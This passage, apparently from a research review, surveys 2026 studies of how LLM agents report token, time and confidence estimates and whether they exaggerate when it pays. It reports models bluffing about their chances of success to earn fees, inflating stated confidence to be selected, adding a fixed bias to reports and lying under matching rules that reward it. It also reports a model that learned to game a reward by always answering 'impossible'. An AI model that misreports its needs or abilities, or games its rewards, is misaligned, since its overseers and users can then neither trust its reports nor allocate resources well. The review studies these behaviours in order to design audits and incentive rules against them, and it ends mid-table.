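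Incentives also work only if agents act on them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language models misreported thoroughly when a rule rewarded it, and that rules that don't reward lying worked even better on them than on people. But responses vary between models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), under a rule that didn't reward lying, one Llama model stated its true value in all 30 trials and another did so in only one, although the second model's bids were usually close to its true value and the outcome was efficient every time.

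### Paying for a share

The *Kelly mechanism* also divides a resource in proportion to what agents ask for, but each agent pays its bid. This is the same contest as the chicks' scramble, with payment in place of effort. Two agents that value the whole resource at 2 and 1 would again get two-thirds and one-third of it, for a total value of 1.67, compared with 2 if the first agent got everything. Under this rule, self-interested bidding always achieves at least three-quarters of the maximum possible value.

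Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran the mechanism with agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. When two self-interested agents each value the resource at 2, each bids 0.5 and has a net gain of 0.5. Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round settled on these bids.

Over ten rounds with a different prompt, the agents cooperated. In one run they cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2. If both had bid 0.1, each would still have received half and gained 0.9. But the prompt had explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, recommended bidding low, and advised the agents to punish a rival that took advantage. The result shows that the models can follow a plan for keeping bids low, but not that they would come up with one on their own.

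Groups of more than two agents failed to cooperate and behaved somewhat erratically when they saw only the total of all bids, although that total is all they need to calculate their own payoffs.

Equal cuts in bids don't change who gets what, but a principal can lose value if agents with different needs match each other's bids. If the agents that value the resource at 2 and 1 both bid 0.1, each gets half and the total value falls to 1.5. Yao and colleagues saw similar matching in a second game, about production quantities. Agents with slightly different valuations acted alike, and only those with very different valuations pursued their own interests. Showing agents only the total of all bids might discourage matching, but the principal would not learn much from erratic bids either.

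### Charging an agent for displacing others

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a more elaborate rule, Audited Pivot Scoring, for agents that compete for attention by reporting how confident they are. Each agent has already produced an answer, and a coordinator selects the answers with the highest reported confidence. The rule then works as follows:

1. It deducts whatever benefit the agent gets from being selected.
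2. It charges the agent for the reported value that the others lost because it took a place. Economists call this a pivot charge.
3. It audits answers at random, including unselected ones, to see whether they are right.
4. If an audited answer was selected and is right, the agent earns the value of its place.
5. Every audited agent also earns a score for the accuracy of its stated confidence.

The rewards in steps 4 and 5 are scaled up to make up for unaudited answers. With a 30% audit rate, for example, each reward is divided by 0.3.

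Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and selection brings a benefit of 0.3. An agent believes its answer has a 50% chance of being right, and its rival reports 60%. If the agent reports 70%, it wins the place. Its accuracy score falls by only 0.04 on average (the square of the 0.2 exaggeration), so under that score alone the agent gains 0.26 by lying. The full rule also takes away the 0.3 benefit, deducts 0.6 for displacing the rival and adds an expected 0.5 for the agent's answer. Including the 0.04 accuracy loss, the agent ends up 0.14 worse off than if it had been honest.

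The accuracy score can't do this by itself, because a tiny exaggeration barely lowers an agent's score and can still get it selected. Deducting the benefit of selection makes honesty the agent's best strategy even without the pivot charge, but the lie in this example then lowers its payoff by only 0.04. The pivot charge increases the loss from lies that change the outcome, which helps when agents calculate their payoffs imperfectly.

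In the experiments, six agents from the Qwen and DeepSeek families competed for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. When only selection mattered, agents raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points compared with a neutral request, and 96% of those that should have missed the cutoff crossed it. Adding an accuracy score cut the increase to 7 points, but 52% of that group still crossed the cutoff.

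The researchers then gave agents a table of the expected payoff from each possible report, without marking the best one:

| Rule | Average gap between report and belief | Crossed the cutoff | Selection matched honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Accuracy score, selection benefit deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

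Under the accuracy score alone, more agents crossed the cutoff with the table than without it, so help with the arithmetic seems to have made a flawed rule easier to exploit. Agents reported almost honestly under Audited Pivot Scoring, but the simpler rule without a pivot charge usually did better. The pivot charge helped when a program chose the reports from slightly noisy payoff estimates, where errors that changed the selection fell from 18.6% to 11.2%. The researchers did not test whether language models would report honestly under the full rule without the table.

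The rule also needs accurate information about incentives. When the program chose the reports and the coordinator misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, only 46.5% of selections matched those from honest reports, still more than the 15% under the simpler rule. The proof that agents report honestly assumes that they care only about the current round, don't collude and are indifferent to risk. Risk matters because payments vary more when audits are rare. At a 10% audit rate, more than half of rounds had no audit, and payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as when every answer was audited.

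Applying the rule to token requests would make audits even harder. An unselected answer already exists, so the coordinator can check it against the truth. But if a company refuses an agent's request for 40,000 tokens, the repair remains unfinished, and finding out how many tokens it needed could mean spending the tokens the company refused.

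## What AI agents report when nothing is at stake

Suppose a company's agent asks for 40,000 tokens for a repair that turns out to need 20,000. Before suspecting exaggeration, the company needs to know how wrong agents' estimates are when a higher figure gains them nothing. Studies of this have found that agents usually underestimate how many tokens they will use but overestimate how long they will take.

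### Asking an agent mid-run how much more it needs

Lin and colleagues, who drew the distinction between internal and external budgets, tested five models in their BAGEN study: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each model worked in four settings:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back
- Search-R1, a set of questions that can take several searches to answer
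- SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics supplier with limits on money, time and storage space

The researchers first recorded each agent doing the task with no budget limit. They then replayed the recording to the same model, paused after each turn, and asked how much more the task would take. They showed the model what it had used so far and a limit on the total, and it answered with a range or the word "impossible". If a run used 2,000 tokens in total, 800 of them by the end of the second turn, the right answer at that point was 1,200, and a range of 900 to 1,100 was too low. Asking during the original run would have distorted the result, because estimating also uses tokens.

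In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges were too low more often than too high. On successful runs, the best combination (Gemini in Warehouse) gave ranges that contained the true figure only half the time. On SWE-bench, the ranges contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44% of the time, depending on the model.

The set-up may explain some of the low estimates. An agent that says it can finish implies that the work fits within the limit, so if the run went over the limit, almost any range would be too low. But the models also tended to underestimate in a pilot on Sokoban and Search-R1, where they gave a single figure instead of a range.

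The most capable agent doesn't always give the best estimates. On Search-R1, Opus answered more questions correctly than Sonnet (76% against 71%), but its ranges contained the true figure less often (23% against 37%). As a run went on, some models got better at judging whether they could finish within the limit, but others got worse.

The models were also slow to detect failure. After using 60% of the budget, they still predicted success in more than 70% of the runs that went on to fail, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. On a task it was going to fail, a coding agent that followed this pattern with a 50,000-token budget would usually still predict success after using 30,000 tokens, and might not ask for help until it had fewer than 10,000 left.

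An agent like this is likely to ask for too little and then request more, perhaps several times. To an observer, this looks the same as the deliberate low bidding described earlier, though the agent may have believed every figure it gave.

### Training better estimates and stopping failing runs

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on a simpler version of Sokoban. The agent could finish within the budget in half of the test cases. Before training, the model judged this correctly only 25.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Fine-tuning it on examples with the correct answers raised its accuracy to about 90%. The researchers concluded that the model already had the ability and mostly needed to learn how to give its answer.

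Estimating the amount was harder. Before training, 10.5% of the model's ranges contained the true figure. After fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers, 47% did, and the middle of the range was typically 28% away from the true figure. Wider ranges contain the true figure more often but are less informative. When the researchers trained the model to give ranges about 2,000 tokens wide, up to 97% contained the true figure, but each range covered most of the 2,500-token budget.

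After similar training, 57% of ranges contained the true figure on Search-R1 and 79% did for costs in Warehouse, but on SWE-bench the model produced no usable ranges. Models trained on one task and then moved to another earned only 17–36% as much reward there, so a company would probably have to train its agents on its own jobs.

Reinforcement learning failed without fine-tuning first. The reward was 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible" and up to 1.8 for a narrow range that contained the true figure. Because the model's ranges were rarely right, it learned to answer "impossible" every time, which raised its average reward per answer from 0.02 to 0.1. Any scheme that rewards accurate requests could have the same problem, because a model may learn to give whichever answer is rewarded most reliably.

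Even rough judgements can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The largest savings came from Warehouse, where the researchers set the targets and limits after each run so that half could not be met. The table shows how much the results depended on the setting. A false alarm is an answer of "impossible" when the agent could finish.

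| Setting | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 4–15% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |

The models responded this way when answering "impossible" had no consequences for them. If that answer ended the run, an agent rewarded only for finished work would have a reason to avoid giving it.

### Predicting a whole job before it starts

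A company often has to set a budget before an agent begins. Bai and colleagues measured how much token use varies between runs of the same task, and they also asked their eight models to predict how many tokens a task would take. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. The tasks were the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Each agent could read the code and run existing tests before answering, but it couldn't start the repair.

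All eight models usually predicted too few tokens. The correlation between predicted and actual use was highest for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, at 0.39, and even there the predictions account for only about 15% of the variation in use. They could still help a company identify jobs that are likely to be expensive, but not set an exact budget.

The instructions included a worked example with an answer of about 1.27 million tokens, which could have influenced the predictions. But when the researchers removed the example for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both underestimated by more, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

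Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task. Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on the prediction as on the task, and GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

More recent tests suggest that agents are still too confident in their forecasts. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs by six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked agents for a range that should contain the actual token count 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 53% of the time when agents forecast the total at the start of a task, and 77% of the time when they forecast the remaining tokens partway through.

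The researchers also built a small statistical model that forecasts token use from past runs. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the statistical model's forecasts at the start were off by 144,000 tokens on average, only slightly better than the agent's 152,000. Partway through the runs, the average error in forecasting the remaining tokens was 80,000 for the statistical model and 126,000 for the agent. A company with good records may therefore be able to predict an agent's needs at least as well as the agent can.

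### Estimates of time

Agents tend to overestimate how long tasks will take them. Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a text, and then timed them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did the same in minutes for 222 longer tasks, using three models that were new in 2026. The table gives the median ratio for the first study and the geometric mean for the second.

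| Model | Study | Forecast divided by actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Garikaparthi | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | Garikaparthi | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Garikaparthi | 0.78 |
| OLMo3-7B | Garikaparthi | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | 1.3 |

Garikaparthi's main finding, that models overestimate how long tasks take by four to seven times, applies only to the two OpenAI models. The small open models' estimates were almost unrelated to the actual times.

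The newest models overestimate task times by much less than GPT-5 did, but they may be no better at estimating their own speed. Their tasks took minutes instead of seconds, so the actual times were closer to the durations that models tend to give. Garikaparthi saw a similar effect when GPT-5 reasoned for longer before answering. Its typical overestimate fell from about nine times to about four because the work took longer.

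An agent can often work out afterwards how long a task took, but it seems to do so by reading timestamps and other clues in its log. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol how long its finished runs had taken, its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. The typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 when they removed the clues.

### Why tokens and time err in opposite directions

The most likely explanation for the high time estimates is that models learned about durations from text about people. Garikaparthi points out that models can roughly estimate how long a task takes a person but can't observe their own speed, which depends on the hardware and how busy it is.

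Newer models partly account for their own speed when estimating how long a task will take. In an early experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 and Sol expected a skilled professional to take three to four times as long as they would themselves. On short tasks, though, neither model expected to be faster than a person.

In another early experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess about an hour and a half for programming tasks. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses looked accurate. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, and its guesses were about four times too high.

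Token use is easy to underestimate because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. Suppose the history starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Twenty steps use 580,000 input tokens, but forty steps use 1.96 million, more than three times as many. The second twenty steps use more because each one also rereads the 40,000 tokens that the first twenty added.

Rereading can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues counted only new tokens at each turn and their models still underestimated. Those models seem to have underestimated the work itself, perhaps by not planning for failed attempts. Agents can underestimate time in the same way. In Garikaparthi's study, GPT-4o got stuck for about ten minutes on each of four longer tasks, and on three of them it had predicted less time than it took.

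The same mistaken beliefs can therefore lead an agent to overestimate time and underestimate tokens. Suppose the agent above expects to take twenty steps of one minute each, but actually takes forty steps of ten seconds each. It forecasts 20 minutes but finishes in under seven, and it forecasts 580,000 tokens but uses 1.96 million.

These errors don't look strategic. No model in these studies stood to get more resources by giving a higher figure, and Lin and colleagues asked for the narrowest range that would still contain the answer. An agent seeking more resources would probably overstate both tokens and time, while one trying to look efficient would understate both. Training may have given models a habit of sounding optimistic about their work, but that habit isn't exaggeration if it doesn't depend on what the model gains from its answer.

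The two studies that found low token estimates tested models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so newer models may underestimate less. A company can test this by having its agents estimate token use for some jobs when the estimates don't affect anything.

### How to test for exaggeration

Agents' honest estimates are biased, so comparing a request with what the job used can make an exaggerated request look honest or an honest one look exaggerated. Suppose a repair needs 40,000 tokens, but the agent expects it to need 20,000 and asks for 30,000 to get more. The agent has exaggerated by half and still asked for too little. Another agent might honestly expect to need 15 minutes on a machine, ask for 15 and finish in five.

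A test for exaggeration has to change only the incentive. The company can do this by replaying a recorded run, which puts the same model in exactly the same position many times. In half of the replays, it tells the model that the grant is already fixed, and in the other half, that the grant will match the answer. The answers with a fixed grant serve as the agent's private estimates, and the others are its requests. If the estimates average 20,000 and the requests average 30,000, the extra 10,000 is a response to the incentive.

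The two versions must define the need in the same way. If a larger grant would lead the agent to do more work, a higher forecast could be honest, so the question should specify an end point, such as the first time all the tests pass. It should also ask how much the agent expects to use, because an agent asked how much it wants might reasonably add a safety margin when its answer decides the grant but not when the grant is fixed.

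Small differences in wording also affect estimates. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko replaced "complete" with "finish" in their question, time estimates changed by 7% for one model and 11% for another. A company should therefore change as few words as possible and not draw strong conclusions from a difference of that size.

The model might still infer what the test is for and adjust its answers, so it would help to measure its private estimate without relying on those answers. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a simple formula to predict, from a language model's internal activity, how many tokens remained in its response. They used models with seven to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Before the model had written anything, the formula's error on natural-language tasks was 12–43% smaller than that from always guessing the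 median length.

In a smaller model, the predicted length jumped by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider its answer. The formula may have been reacting to the word itself rather than to any expectation of more work. It also covers only a single response, while a coding agent's job can involve dozens. To use it, the company would need access to the model's internals. If the method can be extended to whole jobs, it could help show whether an agent that asks for 40,000 tokens expects to use only 20,000.

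## What AI agents report when exaggeration pays

Several experiments from 2026 test whether a model will misstate what it knows. Roughly, they tell the model the truth, give it a reason to say something else, and read its answer. The experiments deal with confidence, rankings and bids instead of tokens, but they show how models respond when an answer affects what they get.

### An agent that earns a fee when hired

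*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that tells a user how likely it is to succeed at a task. The user then either hires the agent or does the task alone. A finished task is worth 1. Working alone takes effort worth 0.50 and always succeeds. Hiring the agent costs 0.10, but the agent may fail.

Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. The agent knows which it is and reports either "85%" or "15%". On average, the user ends up with 0.75 by handing over an easy task, 0.05 by handing over a hard one and 0.50 by working alone, so the user wants to hand over only the easy ones. The agent earns a 0.10 fee whenever the user hires it, even if it fails. By claiming 85% on a hard task, it gains 0.10 and leaves the user 0.45 worse off than working alone.

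The agent has some reason not to exaggerate because there are two rounds. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most over both rounds. Agents also differ in ability: 80% of tasks are easy for an able agent and 20% for a less able one. The user starts with a belief about the agent's honesty and ability, and revises it after each report and result. A user who works alone never learns how the agent would have performed.

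Honest reporting by every agent can't be an equilibrium here. If the user believed that all agents told the truth, they would take a report of 85% to mean that the task was easy. Agents sometimes fail at easy tasks, so the user would blame any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then claim 85%, collect the fee and lose no trust if it failed.

How often a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on its reputation. The table covers the usual case, in which the user hires the agent only if it reports 85%.

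| Reputation | What a bluff does to it | How often the agent bluffs on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | It survives even a failure | Always |
| Fragile | It survives a success but not a failure | Always if the current fee matters more than 85% as much as the next one, otherwise sometimes |
| Exposed | The agent loses the user's trust either way | Always if the current fee matters more than the next one, otherwise sometimes |

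The 85% in the second row is the chance of failing at a hard task. An agent that bluffs collects the current fee for certain but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. When the current fee matters less than that risk, an agent with a fragile reputation can't always bluff, because it would lose too much by failing. But if such agents never bluffed, the user would forgive every failure, and bluffing would carry no penalty. These agents therefore bluff some of the time.

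Agents can also under-report, claiming 15% on an easy task, but only if the user treats a low figure as the better sign of an easy task. Honest agents make this difficult because they report every easy task as easy. If 40% of agents are honest, the strategic ones would have to claim 85% at least 67 percentage points more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. If half or more are honest, under-reporting can't happen in equilibrium.

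### How often the model bluffed

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the agent's role. They gave the model its true chance of success, so a false report could not be an estimation error. They tried 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the first fee, and collected 3,999 valid answers. The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones.

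The next table compares its bluffing with what the theory predicts. The current fee counts as "low" if it matters less than 85% as much as the next one.

| Reputation | Low current fee: theory | Low current fee: model | High current fee: theory | High current fee: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 100% | 59% | 100% | 75% |
| Fragile | 57% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| Too poor to be hired | No prediction | 45% | No prediction | 53% |

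The model was too cautious when its reputation was safe. The researchers also asked it what it expected to earn, and its answers explain much of this caution. In cases where the user was certain to hire it after a high report, it put the chance of being hired at 68% on average. When its next fee was guaranteed, it expected to receive less than half the amount. A model with more accurate estimates might have bluffed more.

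The model may behave differently when it isn't told to pursue a payoff. Here, the instructions described it as "strategic", told it to maximise its payoff and said that a strategic agent's report need not be true. Bluffing ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the instructions, and the headline figure comes from the version with the least bluffing. Other models may behave differently, although the Qwen and DeepSeek agents described earlier also raised their stated confidence when that got them selected.

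In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some more than once, both with and without the game:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers that were correct | 73% | 67% |
| Extra confidence when right, compared with when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

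Overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19. Most of the increase came from a fall in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain, so the incentive to exaggerate may not account for the whole increase. The third row is better evidence that the game made reports less useful. The model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only half as well, and in the game the model reported exactly 100% confidence 56% of the time.

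### What bluffing costs the user

Suppose an agent bluffs on 56% of its hard tasks and reports every easy one truthfully. The table shows the user's total over 100 tasks, using the payoffs above. Working alone on all of them would yield 50.

| Agent | Agent is honest | Agent bluffs and the user believes it | Agent bluffs and the user knows how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able (20 easy tasks) | 55 | 35 | 50 |
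| Able (80 easy tasks) | 70 | 65 | 65 |

The less able agent claims an 85% success rate on 65 tasks, of which only 20 are easy. A user who believes these claims would do better without the agent. A user who knows how often it bluffs can work out that its average success rate on these tasks is 37%. Hiring it is worthwhile only at 60% or more, so this user will do everything alone. That avoids the loss, but the user still misses the gain of 5 that an honest agent would have brought, because the user can't tell from the reports which 20 tasks are easy.

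Arghal and colleagues made a similar calculation for both rounds and all 100 combinations. A user who trusted the model's reports lost 68% of what an honest agent would have added. Missing information caused 71% of that loss, and even a user who knew exactly how the model reported could not have recovered that part.

The 68% figure depends partly on assumptions. About two-thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where the researchers did not measure the model's reports and assumed that a strategic agent would bluff on every hard task. They also applied the able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told it was less able.

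### When an agent would overstate its doubts

The agent in the Confidence Game loses its fee if the user takes over, so, like an agent that bids low to win a job, it has a reason to hide that it needs help. By contrast, a coding agent that asks for more tokens usually has the job already and loses little or nothing by getting help.

A different payoff would reverse the bias. Under the rule for handing a decision to a person, if a mistake costs four times as much as a check, the agent should ask for a check whenever it is less than 75% sure. But if the agent's score counts the full cost of a mistake and only a tenth of the cost of a check, the agent does best to get a check whenever it is less than 97.5% sure. When it is between 75% and 97.5% sure, it therefore gains by claiming to be less than 75% sure. In general, an agent has a reason to overstate its doubts when it bears a smaller share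 of the cost of help than of the cost of mistakes.

Reputation would probably do less to restrain an agent that falsely claims doubt than one that falsely claims confidence. The overconfident agent usually fails, and the user sees the failure. But when an agent gets help by claiming doubt, the user doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded alone.

Arghal and colleagues tested only an agent that earns a fee when it is hired, so their 56% figure doesn't indicate how often an agent would exaggerate its need for help.

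### An exaggeration that the receiver can subtract

A model with an incentive to exaggerate can still convey some information. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) built a test from Crawford and Sobel's theory of free messages. A model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses a number. The receiver does best by matching the true number, while the model does best if the receiver's choice is higher by a fixed amount, the bias, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. The theory predicts that the model's message will reveal only which band the true number falls in, with at most seven bands at the smallest bias and two at the largest.

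The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 39,569 calls. Unless prompted to use bands, the models stated the true number plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With no bias, the models reported the number exactly. Instructions to maximise their own payoff produced almost the same reports as instructions that stressed accuracy and honesty.

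Suppose jobs need between 0 and 120,000 tokens, so a bias of 0.04 is 4,800 tokens. An agent that behaves like these models and needs 40,000 tokens asks for 44,800. A company that knows the bias subtracts 4,800 and grants 40,000, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

If the company doesn't know the bias, it can't work out what an agent needs this way. Suppose half of its agents report truthfully and the other half add 14,400 tokens, which is a bias of 0.12. A request for 54,400 could come from a truthful agent that needs 54,400 or a biased one that needs 40,000. If both are equally likely, the company's best guess is 47,200. Granting that amount leaves the truthful agent 7,200 short and gives the biased one 7,200 too many.

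Seeing more requests doesn't solve this, because a biased agent's requests look just like those of a truthful agent with larger jobs. The company also has to find out what some of the jobs actually needed. Even then, an agent's bias may change from one job to the next. The agent may also start adding more once the company subtracts, as in the earlier example where requests kept climbing. The benchmark could not test whether models would do this, because each model sent only one message and never saw the receiver's response.

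Some of the models could have sent vaguer messages. When the researchers told the models how many bands the theory predicts, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct band in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. The four older models without extended reasoning almost never did. The newer models may have remembered the formula from their training data instead of deriving it.

Vagueness would not have helped the models in this test. The receiver learned from past messages how each model's reports related to the truth, so a vague message only made the receiver's choice less accurate, which hurt the model too. Using bands worsened the models' own results in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about what models would do where vagueness would benefit them.

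The receiver could undo these exaggerations because each true number still produced a different message. In the Confidence Game, hard and easy tasks often produced the same report, so subtracting a fixed amount can't separate them. Token requests could resemble either case. If agents can ask for any amount, a consistent exaggeration keeps their requests in the right order. But if requests are capped at 100,000 tokens and agents add 20,000 to what they need, an agent that needs 80,000 and one that needs 100,000 will both ask for the maximum.

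### Rules that reward lying and rules that don't

If models respond to incentives, removing the reward for lying should make them more honest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested this with rules for assigning people to places, such as job seekers to companies. Five agents, run on either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each knew their true ranking of five places but could submit a different one. Every agent also knew the others' preferences, which made profitable lies easier to find.

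Under the Boston rule, once used to assign school places in Boston, each company immediately and finally accepts the best applicant among those who ranked it first. If an agent honestly lists a popular company first and is rejected, its second choice may already have filled its position. The agent can do better by listing the second choice first. Under deferred acceptance, companies accept applicants only provisionally and drop them if a better one applies later. An agent can then try for its favourite without harming its chances elsewhere, so it never gains by lying.

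The models often lied under the Boston rule, and the lies frequently got them a better place. They were almost always truthful under deferred acceptance, which doesn't reward lying. A lottery in which agents take turns choosing doesn't reward lying either, and the models were truthful in 99–100% of cases under it.

| Rule | Does lying ever pay? | Truthful models | Truthful people in earlier experiments |
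|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for turns | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| A more efficient variant of deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |

The figures for the two forms of deferred acceptance compare models and people on the same sets of preferences. The lottery comparison is less exact because the instructions differed.

A fourth rule, top trading cycles, was an exception. Agents in effect exchange their priorities at different places, and lying never helps them, but in most cases Gemini's agents told the truth only 70–90% of the time. The procedure is harder to follow, so they may not have seen that honesty was best. Lying sometimes helps under the variant of deferred acceptance, but it often left the agents that tried it with a worse place.

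The models sometimes named a rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. They may have been recalling textbook advice. A company that invents its own rule for token requests can't count on such recall, and may need to explain to its agents why an honest request is in their interest.

Honesty can also vary between models under the same rule. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, three agents bid for one item, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Of the two Llama models mentioned earlier, one always bid exactly its value for the item, and the other almost never did. When its value for the item was 90, the less truthful model bid between 75 and 100.

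Its average bid was less than one unit from its true value, so its errors look more random than strategic. The errors did no harm because the next-highest value was 65. If a rival had valued the item at 85, a bid of 75 would have given the item to the wrong agent. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the study is mainly a reason to test each model rather than assume that a sound rule will produce truthful bids.

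### Training an agent to be loyal

A company might try to change the agent instead of the rule. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to protect the interests of the person they act for when dealing with outsiders. In some tasks, the agent negotiates or makes a request while another model tries to work out that person's private information, such as the most a tenant can afford. The agent's reward rises as it makes progress on the task and falls as the other model recovers more private information. In other tasks, the agent has to choose the option that reliable evidence supports despite manipulative messages.

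| Model | Private information leaked, before and after training | Correct choices, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58%, then 19% | 54%, then 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37%, then 6% | 59%, then 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57%, then 13% | 52%, then 80% |

The models also made more progress on their tasks, so they had not simply learned to say nothing. The researchers tested two of them against a model absent from their training, and both kept more than 80% of their reduction in leaks. Training Qwen3-4B on mathematics or stories instead produced no consistent improvement, which suggests that this kind of loyalty has to be trained directly.

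Huang and colleagues checked whether the models had started lying to outsiders instead of withholding information. Reviewers found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, with similar rates before and after training. The study did not test whether agents became more honest with their own principals.

For resource requests, the effect could depend on whom the agent treats as its principal. Suppose each team in a company has its own agent, and the agents share a central pool of tokens. An agent with this training might treat the pool's manager as an outsider. If the manager asks whether 20,000 tokens would be enough instead of 40,000, the agent might withhold the answer, just as it would keep a tenant's budget from a landlord. Training meant to make agents loyal could then make their requests less informative. Nobody has tested this, but a company could avoid the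 ambiguity by telling its agents that the pool's manager is also their principal.

### From confidence and rankings to compute, money and time

A brief search of recent preprints found no experiment that gives a model a known need for compute, money or time, lets its request determine how much it receives, and compares the request with the need. Such a study may still exist. In the closest work, models don't request resources. In *PORA* (2026), a separate controller decides whether the agent gets a short or a long allowance for reasoning at each step. In *R^3-Bench* (2026), models divide a fixed budget among several problems. With moderately tight budgets, three of the six models would have done better by splitting it equally.

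Existing evidence makes it likely that many current models would inflate a request if their instructions said that only finished work counts, that unused tokens carry no penalty and that larger requests bring larger grants. Models have misstated confidence, rankings and plain numbers under comparable incentives, and the benchmark models did so even when told that honesty was important. The size of the inflation is much harder to predict, because the rate of bluffing in the Confidence Game changed by 30 percentage points with the wording of the instructions.

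It is less clear how agents behave when nobody describes the incentive to them. A company is unlikely to tell its coding agent that the agent benefits from extra tokens, so the agent would have to infer this or learn to exaggerate in training. None of these experiments trained a model with a reward for exaggerating and then observed its requests.

The models in the most controlled tests also had exact information, which an agent estimating a repair lacks. Any exaggeration in its estimate would therefore add to the estimation errors described earlier.

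A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell a model that a repair needs 20,000 tokens and then make the fixed-grant comparison described earlier. They could then train a copy of the model on jobs where larger requests bring larger grants, and ask it again without mentioning how requests affect grants.

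## Checking requests and what checking costs

A company that expects its agents to exaggerate their needs can check their requests. Checking takes tokens, money or staff time, so the company needs to know how rarely it can check and still deter exaggeration.

### How often to check

Suppose an inflated request brings an agent extra tokens worth *g* to it. If an audit exposes the request, the company takes those tokens back and imposes a penalty worth *P*. When the company audits with probability *p*, the agent gains *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *P* with probability *p*. Exaggerating doesn't pay if (1 − *p*)*g* is no more than *pP*, which gives:

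audit probability needed = *g* / (*g* + *P*)

If *g* is 10 and *P* is 90, the company has to audit 10% of requests. If *P* is only 10, it has to audit 50%. If the agent has nothing to lose except the extra tokens, it has to audit every request.

This assumes the audit happens before the agent spends the extra tokens. If the agent has already spent them, the company can't take them back, and the audit probability needed rises to *g*/*P*, which is 11% with a penalty of 90 and 100% with a penalty of 10. With a penalty below 10, no amount of auditing would be enough.

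Audits can also cost more than the exaggeration they prevent. Suppose 100 coding agents each need either 20,000 or 40,000 tokens. An extra 20,000 tokens that an agent doesn't need are worth 10 to the agent and cost the company 10. The company audits only requests for 40,000, and each audit costs 20, the cost of repeating a 40,000-token repair.

| Agents that need only 20,000 | Company's loss if all ask for 40,000 | Cost of enough audits if *P* = 90 | Cost of enough audits if *P* = 10 |
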